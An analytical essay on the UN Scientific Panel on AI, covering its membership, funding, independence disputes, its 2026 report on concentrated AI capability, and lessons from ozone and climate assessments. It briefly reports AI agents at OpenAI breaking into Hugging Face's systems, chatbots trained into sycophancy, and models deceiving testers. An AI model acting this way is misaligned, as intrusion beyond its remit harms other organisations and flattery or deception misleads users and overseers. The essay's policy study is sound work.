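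Three UN bodies, ITU, UNESCO and Gill's Office, reviewed the candidates. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Guterres called this an independent review. It was independent of governments, but hardly of the UN. The same three bodies now supply staff to the Panel's secretariat.

No more than two members may share a nationality or employer, and UN employees may not serve. The list Guterres sent to the Assembly had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. IISD notes that China, Germany and the United States had two each. Most of the members came from countries with little of the world's AI capability.

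| | Share of known computing power, March 2025 | Share of notable models, 2025 | Seats on the Panel | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 55% | 2 | 5% |
| China | 15% | 33% | 2 | 5% |
| All other countries | 10% | 12% | 36 | 90% |

Only two members are American nationals, but the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that at least ten work for, or have retired from, an American university or American-owned company. They include a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton, an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a computer scientist from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis.

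Africa has eight members on the Panel and the UN's regional group of Western European and other states has fifteen, though Africa has nearly twice as many countries. Four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Members who work abroad can still judge well what their countries need. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But these careers reflect the same pull of talent towards rich countries that the Panel has to assess.

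Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Of the two Chinese members, Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a research laboratory, and Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. These members know how large developers work, which few outsiders can learn from published papers. Their current or former employers also have a direct interest in what the Panel writes about concentration.

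### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's forty members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and at the same meeting it gave an American and a Mexican seats on a UN inspection body that way.

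The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press reported that she also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes could influence, and that she objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

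The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the Panel's powers. Its forty members summarise civilian research and may not prescribe policy, so they cannot regulate anything. The objection makes more sense if it is about later steps, since governments could base standards or a treaty on a shared account of the risks. The objection also came late. The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, though it could have forced a vote and opposed it, as it did at the same meeting with an unrelated text, casting the only vote against.

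The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN had published the criteria, but three of its own bodies narrowed 2,600 applications to forty in about three months. The Assembly then voted on all forty names together, eight days after the list was announced.

Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel, and Ukraine had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but he had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. He said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank". This somewhat overstates Neznamov's job. According to the UN's biography, he is managing director for human-centric AI at Sberbank, a senior post, but he does not run the bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The concern about a conflict of interest is reasonable, but it applies equally to other members with public roles,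 such as Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote. The group wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. These governments hoped the Panel would support their case for resources, which is also a mild form of pressure on a scientific body. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and fifteen other countries, called on Panel members to uphold their independence, which it considered essential to the Panel's legitimacy.

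The United Kingdom's delegate made the most practical request, urging the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The resolution does not cover any of these matters, so published rules would have given outsiders a standard for checking the Panel's work.

The American vote did not keep anyone off the Panel. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, the two American members, serve in a personal capacity and do not need their government's approval. On 3 March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

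### Who runs the secretariat and who pays

Guterres described the members in February as "independent of any government, company, or institution". Legally, this independence rests on their status as UN experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations govern their conduct. The promise does not require them to give up a salary, a research grant or a government post.

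Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the Office, because UN bodies compete for donors and lobby for larger mandates. The governments wanted the UN to provide administrative help and stay out of the Panel's decisions. The resolution therefore does not name the Office and asks the Secretary-General to draw on capacities across the UN system, but Guterres still made Gill the coordinator.

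According to the Panel, Gill and eight colleagues from the Office handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications for the July report. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They report to the Panel on the substance of the text, but they must keep to the secretariat's timelines and share their drafts with it. Reporting to the Panel gives the text some protection from the Office's influence. Still, the Office has its own policies to promote, including the Compact's commitments on capacity-building, and a report that finds a wide AI divide helps it make the case for them.

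The Assembly provided no new money. It told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute, on condition that their contributions be made public. At the February press conference, a reporter pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July. Guterres answered that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest.

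The Panel's four donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. The secretariat states in its acknowledgement that the Panel could not have done its work without them. All three countries have nationals on the Panel, as do 34 others. Neither the United States nor China gave money, so neither can threaten to withdraw it. But relying on four donors is a weakness, because losing one could disrupt the next report.

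### The dispute over independence

The Panel produced its July report through one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. Within days, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the Panel had named its donors without stating how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. The report also contained no declarations of the members' individual interests. The researchers stressed that none of this was evidence of capture, but found it awkward that a body warning about concentrated power depended on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

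According to the disclosures of interest at the end of the article, Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received Omidyar grants.

The critics had less evidence for their concern about government influence. They asked whether states could filter the Panel's findings, as they can when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The resolution contains no such step, and the UN states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can still influence the Panel more slowly, since the Assembly appoints its members and may decide whether it continues.

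The members present their report as a broad consensus, though nobody has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues also complained that this plays down the differences that forty experts from many fields must have, and wanted the report to give the competing views and the grounds for each. The report does list questions that science cannot yet answer, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, but this list does not show which members disagreed, what they disagreed about, or how the Panel settled it.

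They also noticed that the Panel criticises developers for assessing the safety of their own systems, yet relies on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The Panel could not have avoided this problem entirely, because it may only use existing research and much of that comes from the companies, but it could have explained how it corrected for it. The concentration of AI capability that the Panel has to assess therefore also limits the evidence it can use.

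The report also mentions products from members' employers. It cites Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as a scientific success and includes Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat in an account of open-source AI. There are sound reasons to mention each, and the members concerned may have had nothing to do with those passages. Nobody outside the Panel can know whether they were involved without individual declarations and a record of recusals.

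The Panel's choice of topics caused a second argument in the autumn. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the July report gave so much room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they saw as the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. The Panel had said it planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Its first brief, on 21 September, was instead about AI agents at OpenAI that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the Panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system.

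Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the agents had done what their design made likely. They thought the brief treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a mystery inside the model, and gave legal liability too little weight. This criticism is partly unfair, because the Panel named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and its brief discussed liability along with the difficulty of proving causation. A serious incident two months earlier was also a good reason to change the order of topics. But the Panel alone made that choice, and Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

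Four days after the brief came out, the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026). It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. But the acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with how Guterres described the members in February. The members had stated in July that they had full discretion over the report's content.

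Candidates for the Panel had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their declarations up to date. The UN says this protects the Panel's independence. However, the resolution does not require the declarations to be published, and it does not say who should review them or when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

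Other international bodies go further in different ways. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee to examine them. The critics want the Panel to publish the forms and have a committee examine them. They also want pooled funding and a clear separation between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat.

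The Panel could publish its members' declarations and its working methods without anyone's approval. Only the Secretary-General or the member states could change its funding or move its secretariat. The Assembly could act in its 2027–2028 session, when it reviews the Compact and may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The review comes more than a year before the first members' terms are due to end in February 2029.

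## What the Panel's 2026 report says about concentration

The forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report argues that concentrated AI capability creates political and economic dependence, and that wider access to AI would not by itself remove that dependence. Its account of how concentration arises is persuasive, but the evidence that concentration causes harm is much more uneven.

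### Six weeks of writing

The Panel's members first met in March 2026 and worked mostly online. According to a United Nations transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The report's figures stop in May.

Ressa called the report the floor of the members' concern, not the ceiling. Forty people from different fields and countries had to agree on it, so the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. A claim's inclusion is therefore good evidence that a wide range of experts accept it, but readers can't easily tell how sure those experts are, because the members gave no levels of confidence. Tucker and colleagues want them to add these. Without them, a measurement, such as a share of computing power, can appear beside a feared political outcome in much the same tone. The 386 references range from articles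 in *Nature* to company announcements and news stories.

The report also contains small errors, probably because of the short deadline. The summary gives the share of jobs in 2018 that were new compared with 1945 as over 60%, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60%, for American jobs only and with a baseline of 1940. The members cite a paper presenting a dataset of stereotypes in many languages as support for their claim that the global South is especially vulnerable to misuse of AI. They also credit UNCTAD with finding that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, but that count is the advisory body's and covered only seven initiatives. These errors don't affect the figures on compute and models, which come from published datasets.

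### From economies of scale to dependence

Training a frontier model takes an enormous investment, while serving each additional user costs very little by comparison. These economies of scale, which the Panel calls unprecedented, favour the developers that already have the most compute and customers. The Panel adds that developers increasingly need frontier models to build the next ones. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. A company with the best unreleased model can therefore use it to extend its lead.

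At the launch, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that if AI's capabilities level off soon, other countries will catch up and the concentration of power will be less of a problem. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, he said, the gap will probably widen. He did not predict which would happen.

Private firms make nearly all the leading models, so they decide what data to use, which safeguards to add, who gets access and when to release a model. Some have set risk thresholds above which they promise to restrict a model, but no outsider checks that they do. The Panel's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which in April 2026 found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This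 was a sensible precaution, but it let a private company choose who could defend themselves first.

Buying access to a model gives a country no say in such decisions. The Panel divides the capacity to influence AI into infrastructure, talent, and a government's ability to understand and regulate the technology. Countries that lack computing power or the means to test models risk losing their engineers and the chance to help develop models and shape standards. Most governments in rich countries also lack the necessary technical staff.

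The need for local testing is clearest with safeguards. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Panel also notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, which safeguards designed for other users may not catch. A government that cannot test a model may not discover such problems, and even if it does, it has to ask a foreign company to fix them.

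A dependent country can also lose its access altogether. The Panel mentions "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and expects national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models. It cites no case of such a withdrawal, but one occurred after the report's data ended and before its publication. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, the department lifted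 the order on 30 June, the day before the Panel's report came out.

The episode shows that one government can cut the rest of the world off from a leading model almost overnight. It is weaker evidence of coercion, because the stated reason was national security and American users also lost access.

### Which harms rest on data

The Panel warns that dominant firms can charge rents, meaning more than they could charge if they had to compete. Businesses that do not make AI would also pay these rents, through the prices of chips, cloud services and models. According to the data, few firms control these markets, but the Panel does not estimate how much they overcharge. The risk is probably greater in chips than in models, where customers can choose among many developers.

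The Panel also fears that countries could lose tax revenue. Many governments rely on taxing wages, and AI may shift income from workers to the owners of technology, who often live abroad. In one theoretical model that the Panel cites, labour's share of income falls from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The warning about tax revenue rests mainly on reasoning, because the effects observed so far are mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

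There is more data on political influence, but some of it suggests that such influence does not require concentrated capability. The Panel cites research showing that language models reflect the ideology of their creators, which is worrying if there are few creators. It also cites a study of 37 countries in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because state media had shaped the training data. A government can apparently influence a model this way without owning any compute. Developers and their customers can also tune small open models to be as persuasive as frontier models, so propaganda does not require frontier capability.

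The Panel bases its concerns about regulatory and authoritarian capture on the reasoning that whoever controls the most capable systems could use them to monitor people, influence opinion and resist regulation. It describes surveillance and election deepfakes that have already occurred, but no case in which a government or company took power by controlling frontier AI. The possible damage is serious enough to justify attention before one occurs.

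The best-documented harm is to speakers of neglected languages. Developers train models mainly for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, although over 1,000 have the digital and social foundations to be included. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Concentration is probably only part of the cause, because a language with few texts online and few paying customers would be unattractive even if many developers were competing.

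### The trade-off in open-weight models

When a company runs a model on its own machines, it can read suspicious requests, refuse them, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, anyone can run a copy without the company's knowledge. Users can adapt their copies to a local language or local crops, but they can also train away the safeguards, and the company cannot recall them. The Panel rates four degrees of openness as follows.

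| Type of model | What the developer publishes | Control by others | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final parameters | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The parameters and some of what others need to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
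| Open development (rare) | The whole process of development | Maximum | Almost none |

Nearly all the loss of control over misuse comes from publishing a model's parameters. Once they are public, keeping the training data secret gives users less control but hardly protects anyone. On these ratings, a government that already accepts open-weight models would therefore have little safety reason to object to fuller openness. But the ratings are judgements, and the Panel adds that publishing more of the process also lets others retrain a model for malicious purposes.

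Open models are both useful and dangerous because downloaded copies cannot be switched off remotely. An order like the one of June 2026 could not have disabled a copy already held by a hospital in Nairobi or by a criminal. The Panel considers poorer countries both more dependent on foreign suppliers and less able to cope with misuse, so they may have the most to gain from open models and the most to lose. The Panel does not say which consideration should prevail. It notes that researchers consistently call for safety testing before release, and that local communities need training to adapt and assess the models.

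Even a country that runs only open-weight models depends on a developer to release the next one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rated Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open-weight model, although its developer had not yet released the weights. It scored 46 on the company's index, against 58 for the leading closed model. The gap was only 3 points on the previous version of the index, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests between versions, and 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers. The gap may have widened partly because public tests had overstated the abilities of open models, so the change does not prove that closed models suddenly pulled ahead.

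### Options without recommendations

At the launch, a reporter asked the co-chairs what concrete commitment on concentrated computing power they would seek in Geneva. Another asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Both co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not their job. Bengio said it would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence.

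The report still contains many options, usually with the remark that they may help:

- more computing power, through public or private investment at home, coalitions of countries that pool resources, or the proposed Global Fund for AI;
- more talent, through regional residencies, joint doctoral programmes, and training for schoolchildren and public servants;
- better access for local developers, through open-weight models, computing credits and favourable terms for using closed models;
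- stronger oversight, through national or regional safety institutes, independent testing, incident reports and regular talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers.

Most of these would help the countries that are behind. Independent testing is different, because it would also reduce the leading companies' freedom to judge their own models. The members mention competition law only when asking how existing law could adapt to models that change every week. They do not discuss blocking mergers or requiring companies to share their computing power.

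The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, environmental effects, the full impact of the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects of AI on individuals and societies. The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument but little evidence about which ones work, and this makes it harder to choose among them.

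The main list of seven does not include the effect of concentration on prices and political power, though the chapter on economics suggests further study of who owns the technology and who captures the profits. Since the evidence for these harms is so thin, they should have been on the main list. The Panel thinks national statisticians need access to developers' data, with protection for users' privacy, to measure AI's effects on jobs, firms and trade.

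### Would private investment deepen dependence?

McNeil accepts much of the Panel's diagnosis but thinks its remedies could make the problem worse. Poorer countries would need private money to expand their AI infrastructure, and much of the equipment and expertise would come from the companies that already lead. He describes a country whose own firms build its data centres but still rely on NVIDIA chips, cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and OpenAI's models. That country has more AI capacity, but its government may have no more control than before.

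The Panel's report anticipates part of this, saying that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access while losing practical control, a passage that McNeil quotes with approval. The dependence in his example can be reduced in stages. If the country ran an open-weight model on machines it owned, it would no longer need the foreign cloud or OpenAI, though it would still need foreign chips and, eventually, a newer model. Private investors could finance either arrangement, so the contract terms would strongly affect how dependent the country remained. Turning investors away would not make the country independent, because local businesses could keep using foreign models in foreign data centres.

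McNeil also complains that the Panel recommends no reforms to redistribute control over compute, data and talent. The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, but its members mentioned the Global Fund as something that may help, and they could have described competition law or public ownership in equally neutral terms. Leaving out such options favours expansion over redistribution, even if nobody intended it.

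The Manushya Foundation, a civil-society group, wants the Panel to name the ownership and business model of large technology companies as its central finding. The report has good data on who owns what but much less on whether ownership causes the harms it lists, so the Panel does not yet have the evidence to support such a finding.

### Does the definition of AI hide its makers?

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's language, comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as designed to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both the quoted phrase and the reference to design, which the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored. The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither designers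 nor objectives.

Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, calls this "the system from nowhere". His best example is the passage in which chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Companies released these chatbots after training them on human ratings that rewarded such answers. Governments without their own researchers may copy the Panel's definition into policy, which he fears would make it harder for them to hold anyone accountable. This also matters for concentration, because a regulator has to know who makes the decisions before it can limit their power.

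The definition is a poor basis for assigning responsibility, but Salvaggio overstates how far the rest of the report has the same problem. In its discussion of concentration, the Panel says that private firms make the decisions about safeguards and release. It also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and attributes it to choices in training and deployment. Salvaggio praises a similar sentence about design decisions, though he calls it fleeting. At the launch, Bengio said that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that societies can change.

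Defining AI only by the objectives people give it could exclude systems that a regulator would want to cover, because training can produce behaviour that no developer intended, such as deceiving a tester. A company can still be responsible for a defect it did not intend. The next report could keep the broad definition and add that people and companies design, train and release these systems.

### A yearly report in a fast field

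The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026). By then the figures in the preliminary report will be about a year old. Three tests that the members used to illustrate AI's progress show how quickly such figures age. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI, GPQA Diamond tests science at doctoral level, and FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics.

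The later results come from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Test | Best score in the Panel's report | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45% | 55.5% by August |
| FrontierMath | 88% on Tiers 1 to 3 | 98% on the harder Tier 4 in September |
| GPQA Diamond | About 95% | A legacy test by October |

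By October, Artificial Analysis, a prominent evaluator, had also moved Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list and replaced it with a revised set of 1,000 questions. Within four months of publication, it had dropped two of the three tests from its main index.

Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists a score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, nearly three months before the Panel published its 45% figure. The Panel took that figure from another company's leaderboard, so part of the later rise may reflect different test conditions. The change on FrontierMath is clearer because a model had nearly completed a harder tier than the ones the Panel reported.

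Models with high scores can also make errors on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a task. A health ministry choosing a model would learn more from that result than from a newer score on any of the Panel's three tests.

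The findings about concentration have gone out of date more slowly. Epoch AI's October estimate of the American share of compute was 72%, close to the Panel's 75%, even though total compute had grown rapidly. A yearly report is frequent enough to track changes of that size. The Panel can issue thematic briefs on sudden events, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

Publishing more often would not solve the problem in every field. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, and the models keep improving in the meantime. He and his colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The Panel can summarize studies sooner, but it has no mandate to conduct them.

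## How scientific assessments have shaped international rules before

Scientists with no authority over governments have helped them write global treaties on ozone depletion and climate change. The ozone treaty ended nearly all production of the chemicals responsible, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after the climate treaty. The Scientific Panel on AI has no authority over governments either, so the reasons for this difference are relevant to what its reports could achieve.

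The quality of the science explains little of an assessment's influence on international rules. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) compared the scientific bodies attached to six environmental agreements. It found that a committee's design affects its influence but is "seldom decisive", and that political conflict over the problem mattered more.

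### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. A single chlorine atom could destroy large numbers of ozone molecules, which shield the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The US National Academy of Sciences first predicted an ozone loss of 16%, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2 to 4%, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont's part in the treaty.

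Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit CFC production. British scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than anyone had predicted. In September 1987, while researchers were still arguing about its cause, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Public alarm about the hole was therefore a large part of the reason for the agreement, which is usually credited to scientific consensus.

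Formal assessments had more influence after the treaty existed. Article 6, reproduced in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires governments to review the limits starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Four expert panels covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The economics panel, for example, had to report ten months before the meeting to review the limits, according to UNEP. At that meeting, in London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

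### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s, and it spent years arguing that the science was too uncertain for regulation. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist and the panel's only industry member, took the result to his managers. Less than a week after the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

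DuPont said that it had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe show that it also had commercial reasons, and that the real change had come two years earlier. An American ban on most CFC sprays had left the industry with too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, so customers would not buy them while CFCs remained legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes, and few companies had the skill to compete in it. In 1986 DuPont's scientists also found that growing production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company endorsed international limits. Because the evidence and DuPont's commercial interests both favoured limits, nobody can say how far the evidence alone would have changed its position.

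Other circumstances helped. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, so there were few firms to persuade. CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers hardly noticed that the substitutes were more expensive. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

The trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4* discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Within a year of its entry into force, every member had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and a ban on products containing them was to follow. A country that refused to join therefore could not sell these goods to members unless it could prove it was keeping to the treaty's limits anyway.

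The same treaty worked less smoothly for the pesticide methyl bromide. Its producers and American farmers opposed a ban, experts with industry ties disputed whether the alternatives were feasible, and the US government pushed for exemptions. McFarland's place among the ozone scientists had helped bring a finding to his company's executives, but similar ties slowed agreement on methyl bromide. The AI Panel's members from technology companies could likewise bring findings to their employers or slow agreement.

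### Climate science and line-by-line approval

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Andresen and colleagues think the report may have contributed to the convention. Michael Oppenheimer, a long-time IPCC author quoted in E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, credits the panel with winning the trust of all governments, so they could negotiate "on the basis of the science."

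The IPCC earns much of that trust through an unusual procedure. Scientists write a long report and revise it through several rounds of review. Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until the countries present agree on the wording. The authors take part to keep every change consistent with the underlying report (IPCC, 2024). Governments accept the full chapters without debating each line.

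De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that the approval procedure makes governments active participants in the assessment. A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate approved. Andresen and colleagues report a common suspicion in the global South that "autonomous" science means science by and for the rich North. The approval procedure also addresses that suspicion.

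Approving IPCC reports can take a long time. In 1995 delegates spent two days deciding whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. They chose "discernible". IISD reported that the approval session of March 2023 ended 49 hours late, though it also found that no single delegation had dominated. The procedure is supposed to give poorer countries a say, but no delegates from Africa or South America were still in the room by the end, according to Quartz.

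The IPCC's full assessments appear five to eight years apart, which would be far too slow for AI. The UN's AI Panel avoids this delay because no government has to approve its text. But as a result, no government has endorsed its findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

Approval did not stop emissions from rising after 1992. Nearly every economy depended on fossil fuels, and no small group of producers expected to profit from replacing them. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that the costs of preventing climate change would fall on concentrated interests while the benefits would be spread thinly, which makes resistance easier to organise than support. Andresen and colleagues believe governments would have done even less without the IPCC, which is plausible but impossible to test.

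### The American withdrawal of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The list included the IPCC and the climate convention.

The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* points out. A government can only stop taking part, and the United States had already done so. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988, and it paid nothing that year, after providing about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. American scientists are still taking part, however. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions in the current round of reports, and philanthropies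 are helping to pay for their travel.

Leaving the convention takes a year's notice. The UN's formal announcement to members, *United States of America* (2026), dates the notice to 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a member until 27 February 2027. Its separate exit from the Paris Agreement of 2015 took effect in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In October UNEP raised its projection of future warming by 0.1°C from the previous year, and Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) quotes UNEP citing the American withdrawal as a cause.

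American delegates had spent decades approving IPCC summaries line by line, but this did not bind a later president. The science has continued despite the American withdrawal. The AI Panel can also work without American support, but the US government is best placed to act on its findings and may have no interest in them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel, also chairs an older assessment of AI. Governments asked for this shared account of the science at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and provides a secretariat within its AI Security Institute, according to IISD.

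*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. The 2025 edition had sections on market concentration and the worldwide divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has neither, so of the two, only the UN Panel now has a clear responsibility for the subject.

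| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | The UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominated advisers, who commented on drafts | The Assembly appointed the members but did not review the text |
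| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Position of the US government | Declined to back it | Voted against the Panel's members |
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |

China, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. The United States had backed the first edition. Bengio said that the US government commented on drafts of the second but declined to support the final version. The leading American developers still took part, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewing the text.

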